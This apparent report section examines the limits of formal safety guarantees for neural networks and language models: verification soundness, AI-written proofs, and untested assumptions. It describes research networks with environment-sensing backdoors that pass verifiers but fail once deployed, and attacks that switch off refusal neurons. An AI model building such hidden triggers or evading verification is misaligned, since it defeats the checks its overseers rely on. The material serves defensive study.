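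*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues more broadly that verifying safety is coNP-complete. This means one counterexample can prove a system unsafe, but no known method can confirm that a system is safe in reasonable time in every case. Yao translates logical formulas into AI systems, so a fast verifier for all systems would also solve a famously hard problem about formulas. If P does not equal NP, which nobody has proved, no such verifier exists.

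The hardness result rules out a method that works quickly on every possible system. But a developer needs to verify only one system, and can choose a design that is easy to verify. Sudoku on boards of any size is hard in the same technical sense, yet people routinely solve the newspaper version. Yao defends the focus on the worst case by noting that a capable AI will seek out rare situations in which its safeguards fail. That is a good reason to demand safety on the worst input, but the hardness result is about the system that is hardest to verify, and a system that searches for bad inputs is not necessarily hard to verify.

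Yao extends the result to nonzero error rates, but only to rates smaller than the smallest that any faulty system could have, so the tolerance permits no errors. For larger tolerances, random testing works if the inputs are also random, and 3 million tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a million. Running that many tests takes a lot of computation but is feasible.

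The same paper claims that safe systems have measure zero, meaning that a randomly chosen system has zero probability of being safe. In its own simulation, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) met the safety threshold. The proof considers systems on the border between safe and unsafe, where a tiny change can make a system unsafe. But a controller whose output stays well within the safe range for every permitted input remains safe after any small enough change to its weights, so the safe controllers around it have positive volume.

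A second preprint, *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (Yao, 2025), starts from the fact that neural networks with enough units can approximate any continuous function, and concludes that every useful network must fail catastrophically. But that fact is about what networks of a given kind can approximate, which includes safe and dangerous functions alike. It does not determine which function a particular trained network computes.

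## Checking that the proof describes the system that runs

A theorem about a neural network describes a mathematical function, but the program a company deploys computes that function approximately, on particular hardware. The difference is usually too small to matter, though someone who relies on a proof has to know when it is large enough to matter.

### How a verifier works

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network behaves as required on every input in some region. It works directly from the weights, whereas randomised smoothing relies on votes. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, replaces each number in the network's calculation with a range.

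Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2.$$

Suppose a positive $y$ means "stop sign", and an attacker can move each input by up to 0.1 from the point (0.5, 0.3). Then $x_1$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, and $x_2$ is between 0.2 and 0.4, so $h_1$ is between 0.6 and 1, and $h_2$ is between 0 and 0.4. A few additions are therefore enough to show that the output is at least 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for all of the infinitely many inputs in this range, so the attacker cannot change the answer.

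The true minimum is 0.4. The method underestimates it by combining the lowest $h_1$, which needs $x_1 = 0.4$, with the highest $h_2$, which needs $x_1 = 0.6$. If the attacker can move each input by 0.2, the calculated minimum falls to −0.2, and the verifier returns "unknown" even though the true minimum is still positive. The verifier can still prove that the minimum is positive by splitting the range of $x_1$ into quarters and repeating the calculation on each, which gives a calculated minimum of 0.1 every time.

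Better verifiers use linear inequalities that track shared inputs, and they choose carefully where to split. Splitting still takes a lot of computation. Halving the range of every pixel once in a 28 × 28 image would produce $2^{784}$ pieces. Researchers showed in 2017 that the general problem is NP-complete for a common type of network, so probably no method is fast in every case.

A successful run proves that the network gives the same label to every input in a region around one example. As with a smoothing certificate, that label may still be wrong, and each new example needs its own proof.

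### Exact numbers and rounded ones

The calculation above used exact arithmetic. Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, about seven in the 32-bit format. Near 100 million, the numbers this format can store are 8 apart, so 100,000,001 rounds to 100,000,000. A computer using this format therefore gets 0 for 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 if it works from left to right, but 1 if it does the subtraction first. The problem starts at much smaller numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, where 256 + 1 is 256.

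A neural network's computation consists mostly of long sums. A graphics processor (GPU) splits each sum among many small units and combines the partial results in an order that can depend on the chip, the software library and how many inputs it handles at once.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier theoretically sound if everything it proves is true of the network in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if everything it proves is true of every output the deployed program could produce. They prove that the usual ways of achieving theoretical soundness, including interval bounds, do not guarantee practical soundness when the order of operations is unknown or varies.

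This problem is different from the older one of rounding errors inside the verifier, which many verifiers already handle by rounding their lower bounds down and their upper bounds up. Even a verifier that made no rounding errors would describe the network as computed in exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its calculations.

### Networks that detect where they are running

To show that the gap matters, Szász and colleagues built networks that behave differently in different computing environments. They took a handwritten-digit classifier with about 166,000 parameters and added "detector" neurons whose output depends on how the computer does arithmetic.

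One detector computes $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$, which is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. Another adds up 512 ones, then adds $2^{53}$ and subtracts it. In that order, 64-bit arithmetic gives the correct 512. If the computer adds $2^{53}$ before the ones, each 1 disappears in rounding and the result is 0. The detector's output controls a backdoor that makes the network give wrong answers. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly with the backdoor off and 0.11% with it on.

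The researchers ran the three order-sensitive networks in eight environments, covering every combination of two software libraries, a CPU or a GPU, and batches of one or ten images. They then ran eight well-known verifiers on the networks in ten configurations, with 100 images each.

| What the backdoor reacts to | Environments that switched it on | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (32 or 64 bits) | every one with the targeted precision | 10 of 10 |
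| Order of addition, easy for verifiers | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest (the 512 ones) | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

In one case, changing the batch size was enough to trigger the backdoor. With the PyTorch library on a GPU, the easy network was 0.11% accurate on single images and 98.11% accurate on batches of ten. A team that tested it in batches of ten and then ran it on single images for users would have deployed a broken classifier despite its high test accuracy.

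The two rows in which every verifier failed need qualification. In the precision test, the researchers always put the backdoor in the precision the verifier was not using, so a company that verified at its deployment precision would have had a better chance. The hardest order-sensitive backdoor never switched on in any environment they tried. They argue that a verifier should cover every order a complex system might use, because nobody can list them all. That is the right standard for a proof, but the result shows a possible failure rather than one they observed. They attribute the four successes in the third row to luck, because those verifiers happened to use wider bounds or a different order.

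### Sabotage and accident

How likely is such a failure in a network that nobody has tampered with? A standard result in numerical analysis helps here. If a computer adds $n$ numbers in any order, the error is at most about

$$n\,u\,\sum_i |x_i|,$$

where $u$ is the largest relative error from rounding one number, about $6\times10^{-8}$ in 32-bit arithmetic. The largest sums in the digit classifier have 1,568 terms. If their absolute values add up to 10, the error is below 0.001. Errors pass into later layers and can grow there, but a proof that leaves a gap of 0.2 would normally survive them. An accidental failure needs a near tie, in which the proved minimum is barely above zero. Szász and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration that reordering the operations can be enough to create misclassified inputs, so near ties do occur.

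The backdoor works because the saboteur chose enormous weights that cancel each other out. When the network adds 512 ones, the formula allows an error of about 1,000, which is more than enough to turn 512 into 0. A company that trains its own network has little reason to fear this, but the risk is greater for a company that deploys a network downloaded from a stranger, even after verifying it.

Calculating exactly what the deployed program might output takes a lot of computation. For each sum, the verifier would have to find the orders of addition that give the lowest and highest results. There are more than 34 million ways to add ten numbers two at a time. Szász and colleagues prove that simple shortcuts, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always find the lowest result. They suspect that the search is NP-hard, because a very similar problem is. They conclude that practically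 sound verifiers will need strong assumptions about the environment, such as a fixed order of operations that the verifier copies exactly. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as scaled integers and has a bounded rounding error.

This may be too pessimistic. A verifier could widen each range by the error formula above, which covers every order of addition and takes almost no extra time. On the 512 ones, the widened range would include 0, so the sabotaged network would not pass. However, the verifier would return "unknown" more often, since the formula usually overestimates the error. The method also requires knowing the precision, and it assumes that the software only reorders the additions. Some fast routines for image networks use a different formula, so they would need their own error bound.

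### How large a network verifiers can handle

Verifier developers compare their tools at an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Eight teams took part in 2025, with 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones. VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, is among the largest networks in the competition's benchmark collection, and most of the other networks are far smaller. The easiest verification problems for VGG-16 let the attacker change a single pixel, and the hardest allow small changes to every pixel.

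Language models in use have from a few billion to more than a trillion parameters, so the largest are several thousand times the size of VGG-16. The range of inputs adds to the difficulty. A verifier of image classifiers examines a small box around one picture, whereas a useful guarantee about a chatbot has to cover every prompt a user might type. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{450}$ prompts of exactly 100 tokens. They don't form a small box around any one prompt, and two prompts that differ only by the word "not" may need opposite answers.

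### Changes after the proof

A proof about one version of a network can stop applying after a routine change, such as quantisation, which stores the weights in fewer bits to save memory. A 4-bit format has only 16 possible values. If they are evenly spaced between −1 and 1, rounding can move a weight by 0.067, about two million times as much as 32-bit rounding moves a weight near 1. No reasonable allowance for rounding covers that, so the team has to verify the quantised network itself. The team also has to verify the network again after any further training, even a short run to fix one fault, because training can change every weight.

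Moving a model to different hardware doesn't change its weights, but it can change the precision and the order of operations. If the proof allowed for both changes within stated limits, the team only has to confirm that the new hardware stays within those limits. Otherwise, the team has to repeat the proof.

Giving a model new tools can mean that a proof about it no longer applies, even if the network and the computer stay the same. Suppose a team has proved that a model never shows a stored password on the user's screen when the prompt comes from a fixed set of forms. If the model is later allowed to read web pages, strangers can write part of its input, which the proof assumed came only from the forms. The proof also doesn't cover any email the model is allowed to send, because it is only about text on the screen.

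A company can automate part of this check by comparing a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of the weights it verified with the hash of the weights it serves. But identical weights produced both 98.11% and 0.11% accuracy in the experiments above, so the company also needs to record the library version, the precision, the batch size and the list of tools. Proofs about ordinary software also have to be kept up to date, and *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), an interview study of 30 people who verify programs, reports this maintenance as an underexplored obstacle.

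### Proofs written by AI

AI has made proofs about ordinary software much easier to produce. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean, a language in which a small, trusted program can check every step.

In October 2026 the company applied the same ability to security. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents proofs about 123 open-source libraries, produced with Theorem, a formal-methods company. The work started from fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of partly random inputs to try to crash it. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for open-source software, using small test programs that pass data to a library. Each test program already implied that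 no input should crash the library, so software could convert the tests into formal statements for Claude to prove.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for each of 239 entry points and every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all.

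Trying to prove code correct also exposes bugs, because a false statement can't be proved and the place where the attempt gets stuck often points to the reason. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, an XML parsing library. The proofs total about 180 million lines.

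The guarantees hold within a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor. The proofs are about compiled machine code, so they don't require trust in the compiler. But most servers have x86 or Arm processors, and if a company compiles the same library for x86, the proofs don't cover the resulting machine code. The proofs are still strong evidence about the source code, since most memory errors in it would affect both versions. They can't rule out an error that the x86 compiler introduces, or one in a routine that exists only for x86.

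Work on closing this gap has started. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a machine-checked proof of a complete x86 Linux program, including the standard C library built into it. The two companies believe it is the first published proof of its kind. Leip says x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V.

A theorem proved for one entry point to a library also doesn't cover applications that call other functions, or that call the same functions in an order the test never uses.

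### The specification problem

Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, so mathematicians can confirm that the 13-million-line proof establishes the right result without reading the proof. Statements about software are rarely so simple. A theorem that a decompression library never crashes is short, but a library that always returned an empty file would satisfy it.

Claude also proved a stronger result, that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the format. The standard dates from 1996, before Claude existed, so it is an independent account of what the code should do. Most software has no such document, so someone has to write one. If the same AI model writes the program, the specification and the proof, it can repeat one misunderstanding in all three.

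Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a verification company, which has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but their example supports it. An Anthropic engineer asked Claude to translate one of the company's own software packages into Lean and look for faults. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes for real bugs, and Tolmach and Klaus call this an excellent way to find them. But a proof about a translation covers the original program only if the translation is faithful, so the exercise did not establish that the code was correct. The library proofs avoid this particular problem by working on the machine code.

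Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but points out that people mean many different things by "formally verified", and that verified systems can still have bugs. A buyer should therefore ask for the theorem itself. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) gives a good list of what to look for: the property, the model of the system, the assumptions, the simplifications, and the link between the formal version and the deployed one. The proof checker verifies the rest, even if it runs to millions of lines.

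The specification can be tested too. One way is to plant a bug in the program and try to prove the theorem again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification doesn't exclude that bug. Another way is to look for a real run of the program that satisfies all the assumptions, which would show that they don't contradict each other. If they did, every statement would follow from them, and the checker would accept a proof that the program never crashes even if it does.

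### Ordinary code and language models

The same methods may not soon be enough to prove that a language model behaves well. Making proofs easier to write helps, but this task differs from the one the methods already handle in ways that writing more proofs doesn't address.

"The model never helps anyone make a poison" has no exact meaning in terms of the machine's state, unlike "the program never writes outside its memory buffer." Formalizing it would require a rule that decides which of all possible texts are helpful to a poisoner, and the answer can depend on who is reading and what they already know. If a team used a second neural network to classify the texts, the theorem would show only that the model never writes anything the classifier flags, and the classifier can misclassify text.

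Ordinary code also tends to contain the reasons why it is correct. If a loop stops when its counter reaches the length of a list, that condition is the main step in a proof that the loop never reads past the end. A language model's weights come from training, so there may be no short reason why the model refuses a certain request. The model may not even refuse every time, in which case the claim that it always refuses is false and can't be proved.

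The proofs engineers can write are about the software around the model. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a new project that aims to build verified software for serving language models to many users, with funding from the British research agency ARIA. One danger it addresses is data leaking between customers whose requests share a GPU. A proof that their data stays isolated would hold however the model behaved.

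The same approach can restrict an AI agent. A verified mail gateway could guarantee that the agent writes only to addresses on an approved list, even if the agent tries to get around the gateway, but it could not guarantee that the messages are honest. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), which ranks formal verification ninth in importance on its research agenda, argues that securing only the parts that people can define formally would still substantially reduce the ways an AI agent could exploit a system.

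Experts disagree about how much further this can go. In *Expert Survey* (2025), 12 specialists rated the importance and tractability of building verifiable and robust AI architectures, and no other research area divided its raters as much. Their tractability ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, compared with 0.7 for the oversight and monitoring of language-model agents. The survey predates the 2026 work on AI-written proofs, which may have changed some opinions about how much effort proofs take. That work gives less reason to reconsider whether anyone can write down what a well-behaved language model is.

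## How often assumptions are checked

Nobody seems to know how often researchers check the assumptions behind safety theorems. A brief search found no census of theorems about deep learning safety, or any count of those whose assumptions have been tested. The closest evidence is a survey of a neighbouring field and some audits of the theory of how networks train.

### Four levels of checking

People mean different things when they say that someone has checked an assumption, so it helps to separate four levels.

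- Stated: the authors write the assumption down, so readers can see what might go wrong.
- Argued for: the authors give reasons to believe it, such as earlier results on similar models.
- Measured by the authors: they test it, usually on a few models of their choice.
- Measured by others: independent researchers test it on other models.

Independent measurement matters because authors choose the model, the data and the quantity to measure. For instance, Wolf and colleagues measured the average gap between good and bad tokens, although their theorem requires the smallest gap.

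One theorem can depend on assumptions at several levels. Attackers who have a model's weights can look for the neurons that make it refuse harmful requests and switch them off. *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) defends against this by switching those neurons off during fine-tuning and training the model to refuse without them, so that other neurons learn to produce refusals.

Their theorem supposes that a layer has $s$ safety neurons and that an attacker can exploit each one independently with probability $\alpha$. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is $1-(1-\alpha)^s$. If the defence puts a fraction $\rho$ of the neurons out of reach, the chance falls to

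$$1-(1-\alpha)^{(1-\rho)s}.$$

Suppose there are 100 neurons, each exploitable with probability $\alpha$ = 2%. If the neurons are independent, putting half of them out of reach lowers the attacker's overall chance of success from 87% to 64%. If they all share one weakness, so that the attacker can exploit either all of them or none, that chance is 2% with or without the defence. The improvement in the theorem therefore depends on independence, which is doubtful for neurons that read the same inputs and learned from the same examples.

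Gao and colleagues state the independence assumption but don't argue for it. They leave it out of their discussion of the assumptions and report no test of it in the main text or the proof. They do argue for another assumption, that a linear classifier can roughly separate harmful prompts from benign ones. They cite earlier studies and suggest that a team estimate the error rates on held-out data.

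A rough test of independence would be to switch off random groups of safety neurons and count how many refusals fail. If switching off a single neuron breaks 2% of refusals, switching off 50 should break about 64%. A very different number would be evidence against independence.

The theorem's proof also assumes that the attacker cannot target the switched-off neurons, but the defence switches them off only during training, and the released model runs with all of them on. The experiments are much better evidence that the defence works. On Llama 3.1 8B, an attack on safety neurons succeeded 89% of the time without a defence and 4% with this one.

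### The closest count

The closest systematic count covers cyber-physical systems, which are machines controlled by software, such as cars and factory robots. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) collected 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and run-time safety checks, and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from them.

The researchers used grounded theory, a social science method of building categories from the material instead of starting with a fixed list. They looked for the word "assume" and for phrases such as "given" and "provided that". They gave each assumption one or more of 14 tags, then sorted the tags into four groups. To check consistency, they coded a sample of 10% to 20% twice. They left out claims that no observation could refute, such as "the environment behaves reasonably".

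More than half of the 637 tags (53.8%) concerned the mathematical model of the system. Two broad tags in this group, for how the model simplifies the system and how faithful it is, made up 49.8% of the total. The remaining 4% in this group, about 25 tags, came from the two that concern neural networks. Sensing and perception together made up 8.5% of the total.

Safety was the most common type of guarantee, but only a small share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees were about neural networks. Assumptions about perception also made up a smaller share for safety guarantees than for guarantees of performance or feasibility. This is surprising, since a car can't reliably avoid a pedestrian it hasn't detected. Li and colleagues conclude that many papers leave the link between perception and safety implicit.

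Such assumptions can be precise. The safety proof in one surveyed paper covers a controller that sometimes loses sensor readings, and it assumes that at most $k$ readings are missing in any window of $m$. An engineer could set $k = 2$ and $m = 10$, for example, and check the assumption against a log of the sensor.

These figures count the assumptions that appear in papers, not how many were tested. The 4% is also hard to interpret, because some of the papers presumably study systems without a neural network. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their broadest tag may include assumptions about networks and sensors. Even so, a reader can't tell which property of the network to measure when the only assumption in a paper is "the model is accurate." The steering theorems are clearer, because Wolf and colleagues number their assumptions and write each one as a formula.

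Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, also describe assumptions in this field as typically informal, and argue that the problem gets worse when one component is a language model. They propose three layers of safeguards for AI agents, in which each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. If each layer works with probability 0.99, all three work with probability at least 0.97, because the chances of failure add up to at most 0.03. But someone has to establish each 0.99 figure, and Bensalem and colleagues list as an open problem how to do so from the dependent data that agents produce.

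### What peer review asks for

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist and rejects papers that omit it. In the 2026 checklist's item on theory, the conference asks for "the full set of assumptions and a complete (and correct) proof". In the item on limitations, it tells authors to point out strong assumptions and reflect on how they might fail in practice. It doesn't ask authors to test their assumptions in either item, so they can satisfy both without running a model.

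NeurIPS tells reviewers that "empirical validation is not necessary" for papers whose main contribution is theoretical, and that they shouldn't penalise a lack of experiments. It also tells them to weigh assumptions against the novelty of the result and the norms of the existing literature. An untested assumption can therefore become more acceptable just because many earlier papers made it.

Other venues have similar rules. IJCAI, a general AI conference, has a voluntary checklist that includes stating assumptions clearly and formally. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions on language technology, asks authors how robust their results are when strong assumptions fail. ICML, another large machine learning conference, asked reviewers on its 2025 review form whether they had checked any proofs. The missing factor of 2 in Wolf and colleagues' Theorem 1 shows why that question is useful.

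In the *Reproducibility Checklist* for its 2023 conference, AAAI asked authors whether all theoretical claims "are demonstrated empirically to hold", but they could answer "no" or "not applicable". A "yes" would not show that a claim's assumptions hold, since steering a model can improve its average behaviour while violating the assumed margin on many questions.

### Audits of the theory of training

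Some of the best examples of checking come from optimisation theory, which studies how training reduces a network's loss. Many of its theorems assume the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) or smooth (its slope changes by at most a constant $L$ times the distance moved).

In *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024) measured how well these assumptions described real training. They trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet datasets, and two early language models, BERT and GPT-2. In each case they used two standard training algorithms, SGD with momentum and AdamW.

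Nobody can compute whether a loss with millions of parameters is convex everywhere. Tran and colleagues therefore measured the quantities that the proofs use. For convexity, they computed

$$\frac{\sum_t \nabla F(x_t)\cdot(x_t-x^*)}{\sum_t \left(F(x_t)-F(x^*)\right)},$$

where $F$ is the loss, $x_t$ the weights at step $t$, and $x^*$ the final weights from an earlier training run. A convex loss gives a ratio of at least 1; for $F(x)=x^2$ it is always 2. A ratio between 0 and 1 weakens the usual guarantee without destroying it. If the ratio is negative, the downhill direction led away from $x^*$ on balance, and the argument collapses.

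On CIFAR-10 the ratio stayed above 0.5. On BERT it stayed above 0.1, so the standard argument would still work, but its bound could be up to ten times weaker. On GPT-2 it was negative for both training algorithms, and ImageNet showed a similar lack of convexity.

The smoothness constants $L$ were finite but often huge, from a thousand to a million. The textbook guarantee for plain gradient descent requires a step size below $2/L$, which is 0.000002 when $L$ is a million.

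Standard proofs for smooth losses imply that, after each step, the loss should on average still slope downhill in the direction of that step. In almost every deep learning experiment it sloped uphill, as if the algorithm were bouncing between the walls of a ravine, yet training still succeeded. The exception was GPT-2 on one dataset, and there too the slope turned uphill when the researchers shuffled the data. The same measurement found the expected downhill slope on simple convex problems, so the method seems sound.

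These models are small by current standards, and the results don't show which assumptions would fail in a 2026 model. The approach applies to newer models better than the specific numbers do. If the inequality that a proof needs is false, any assumption that implies it is also false, so replacing one such assumption with another can't make the proof apply.

Tran and colleagues also tried changing the algorithm so that theory would describe it. If each update $\Delta$ is multiplied by a random number $s$ from an exponential distribution with mean 1, then

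$$\mathbb{E}\left[F(x+s\Delta)-F(x)\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla F(x+s\Delta)\cdot\Delta\right].$$

This follows from integration by parts and requires neither convexity nor a small $L$. On GPT-2, the running totals of the two sides stayed close. As with the random changes in SmoothLLM, the added randomness makes the assumption true by design.

Later work tries to build theory on assumptions that fit better. In *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning*, Shulgin (2026) gives each layer its own smoothness limit, which can vary with the size of the gradient. Shulgin tested this assumption while training NanoGPT, a small language model, and found that it fitted the measurements better than a single constant did. The measurements covered only the paths that training took.

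Researchers have also tested generalisation theory. In 2019 Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 image networks and compared over 40 measures meant to predict test error. Measures of how sharply the loss curves around the final weights did fairly well, while several based on the size of the weights tended to predict higher error for networks that had lower error. In 2020 Dziugaite and colleagues looked at the worst results instead of the averages, and found that even measures that did well on average failed badly in some settings.

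### Who has tested what

The guarantees in the table were chosen to illustrate different kinds of assumption, so they can't be used to estimate how often researchers check assumptions or how often assumptions fail.

| Guarantee | Assumption | Who tested it | Models | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering improves behaviour | Linear separability with a margin | Wolf and colleagues | Llama 2 13B | Positive average gap; smallest gap unknown |
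| Steering improves behaviour | Linear separability with a margin | Tan and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, Qwen 1.5 14B | False for almost half the questions in several datasets |
| Both steering theorems | Local linearity | Wolf and colleagues | Llama 2 13B | Roughly true at small coefficients |
| Both steering theorems | Local linearity | Xu and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B | Log-odds linear only at small coefficients |
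| Ceiling on helpfulness | Random off-target noise | Wolf and colleagues | Llama 2 13B | Pooled changes looked random, which could hide a bias |
| Ceiling on helpfulness | Random off-target noise | Yang and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Some effects depended on the vector's sign |
| Randomised smoothing | Attacker makes only small changes | Nobody can test this on the model | None | Depends on the attacker |
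| SmoothLLM | Attacks fail after $k$ changed characters | Kumarappan and Mehrotra | Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B | Attacks weakened, but some still succeeded |
| Conformal prediction | Exchangeability | *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* | Language models on MMLU | Coverage often too low on new subjects |
| Long prompts can misalign a model | A component that always behaves badly | Wolf and colleagues | Llama 2 models | Tested only with a fine-tuned stand-in |
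| Neural network verification | Program matches exact arithmetic | Szász and colleagues | Digit classifier | False for sabotaged networks |
| Limit on dangerous Predictors | Cap on the effect of training | No test found | None | Unknown; the cap is not directly computable |
| Limit on attacks against neurons | Independent neurons | No test in the main text or proof of Gao and colleagues | None | Unknown |

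In the steering rows, the independent tests gave less favourable results than the authors' own. The later researchers measured different quantities, and some set out to find failures, so the difference doesn't show that the authors chose easy cases. But a team that relied only on the original measurements would have been too optimistic about the margin.

### Why checks are rare

The effort required partly explains why assumptions go unchecked, though perhaps less than it seems. Labelling every token in a vocabulary as good or bad for hundreds of queries would take a lot of work. Other checks take very little, such as running a model with and without steering and comparing the scores. Li and colleagues likewise point out that reporting basic quantities such as calibration errors for neural networks in cyber-physical systems needs no new analytic tools.

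Incentives are probably a bigger obstacle to checking assumptions. A theorist who tests an assumption and finds it false has weakened their own paper with a test that reviewers didn't ask for. NeurIPS tries to reduce this disincentive by instructing reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations.

Researchers who test someone else's assumption and find that it fails may have trouble publishing the result. NeurIPS sets a high bar for papers about negative results, which must contradict a popular belief. If most researchers already doubt an assumption but keep using it because it makes proofs possible, a paper showing that it fails may look unsurprising. A theorem that relies on the assumption fits the norms of the literature and is then easier to publish, even though the negative result might be more useful to anyone deploying a model.

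Some quantities also cannot be measured directly. Gao and colleagues say their guarantee uses quantities that a team can estimate from fine-tuning logs. One of these is the share of the true safety neurons that the defence covers, but they acknowledge that nobody can directly observe which neurons those are. A sample of queries can only overestimate a worst-case margin, and measuring a model cannot show what an attacker will try next year. In such cases the best option may be to follow Tran and colleagues and measure the quantity that the proof uses, in the conditions where the system will run.

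### The case for idealised theorems

Many theorists would reply that a theorem can be useful without describing a real system. For example, researchers designed the training algorithm AdaGrad by proving an upper bound on its error for convex problems and choosing the version that minimised it. AdaGrad later inspired Adam, whose variant AdamW trained the networks in Tran and colleagues' audit, including those whose losses were clearly not convex. Requiring researchers to verify convexity first might have delayed a useful idea.

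Researchers can also test a theory's predictions directly. Shulgin analysed Muon, a training algorithm that replaces a compute-heavy matrix calculation with an approximation. The analysis implied that a cruder approximation needs smaller steps, and experiments on NanoGPT confirmed this.

A successful prediction is sometimes weak evidence for the assumptions behind it. Wolf and colleagues predicted that helpfulness would fall roughly as a parabola around zero steering, and it did. Almost any smooth curve looks like a parabola near its peak, so many other assumptions would have led to the same prediction.

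The AdaGrad defence is convincing for research, especially in optimisation, where failures are easy to see. If a training algorithm is bad, the loss stays high, and engineers switch to another one within days. A safety method can fail without such a signal. A steered model may refuse every harmful request in a test set and still comply with one worded in a way that nobody tried, so researchers correct a mistaken safety theorem much more slowly.

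## Weighing a guarantee in a deployment decision

Even after testing a theorem's assumptions and confirming that it describes the deployed system, a team will have some doubt about whether the theorem applies. In most deployment decisions, that doubt matters more than the size of the bound.

### Doubt about the argument itself

In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg asked how far to trust a calculation that a disaster is extremely unlikely. Their main example was the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. If $X$ is the disaster and $A$ means that the argument against it is sound, then

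$$P(X) = P(X\mid A)\,P(A) + P(X\mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

Let $X$ be the harm in question and $A$ the event that the safety argument is sound. The total risk is $P(X) = P(X\mid A)P(A) + P(X\mid \neg A)P(\neg A)$. For a safety theorem, $A$ means that the proof is correct and that every assumption is true of the system in use. The theorem bounds only $P(X\mid A)$.

Suppose a theorem bounds the chance of a harmful failure at one in a million. The team thinks there is a 5% chance that the theorem's assumptions are false, in which case the system will fail 10% of the time. The total chance of failure is $0.95 \times 0.000001 + 0.05 \times 0.1$, or about 0.5%, which is roughly 5,000 times the bound. Improving the bound to one in a billion would leave the total at about 0.5%, while reducing the chance of false assumptions to 1% would lower it to about 0.1%. The bound contributes more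 to the total than the risk of false assumptions only if the chance that they are false is below about one in 100,000.

The theorem is still worth having. If the team would otherwise have expected a 10% failure rate, the theorem lowers that estimate by a factor of 20, though the bound alone would suggest a factor of 100,000.

Ord and colleagues give an example of a false assumption. In 1954 American physicists expected Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test, to release about as much energy as 6 million tonnes of TNT. It released the equivalent of 15 million tonnes because lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, reacted when they had assumed it would stay inert. More careful arithmetic from the same assumption would have given the same wrong answer.

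A 5% doubt about a guarantee's assumptions can mean either a 5% chance that they are false for every query or near certainty that they are false for 5% of queries. If 10% of queries fail when the assumptions are false, then over a million queries the first case gives a 95% chance of almost no failures and a 5% chance of about 100,000, while the second almost certainly gives about 5,000. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases, but a company that could insure against 5,000 failures might not survive 100,000.

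### Several assumptions at once

Most theorems need several assumptions to all be true. If three independent assumptions each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is $0.9^3$, or about 73%. If they are not independent, the chance can be anywhere from 70% to 90%. It is 70% when no two are ever false together, because the three 10% chances of failure then add up to 30%, and 90% when all three are false in the same circumstances.

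A single theorem is more likely to apply when its assumptions tend to fail together than when they fail separately. The steering theorem about behaviour is probably an example. Very strong steering takes the model out of the range where its response is linear and also turns the direction of the shift, which can destroy the margin, so doubt about one assumption overlaps with doubt about the other. A long list of individually plausible assumptions can leave a theorem with very little support. If ten assumptions each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 35% if they are independent and zero in the worst case.

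### Where the probabilities come from

A team can measure some of these probabilities. Linear separability is true or false for each query, so the team can estimate how often it fails by testing random queries. If the team will accept one failure in 10,000 queries, and the system fails on 10% of the queries where the assumption is false, then the assumption can be false for at most 0.1% of queries. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 random queries with no violations.

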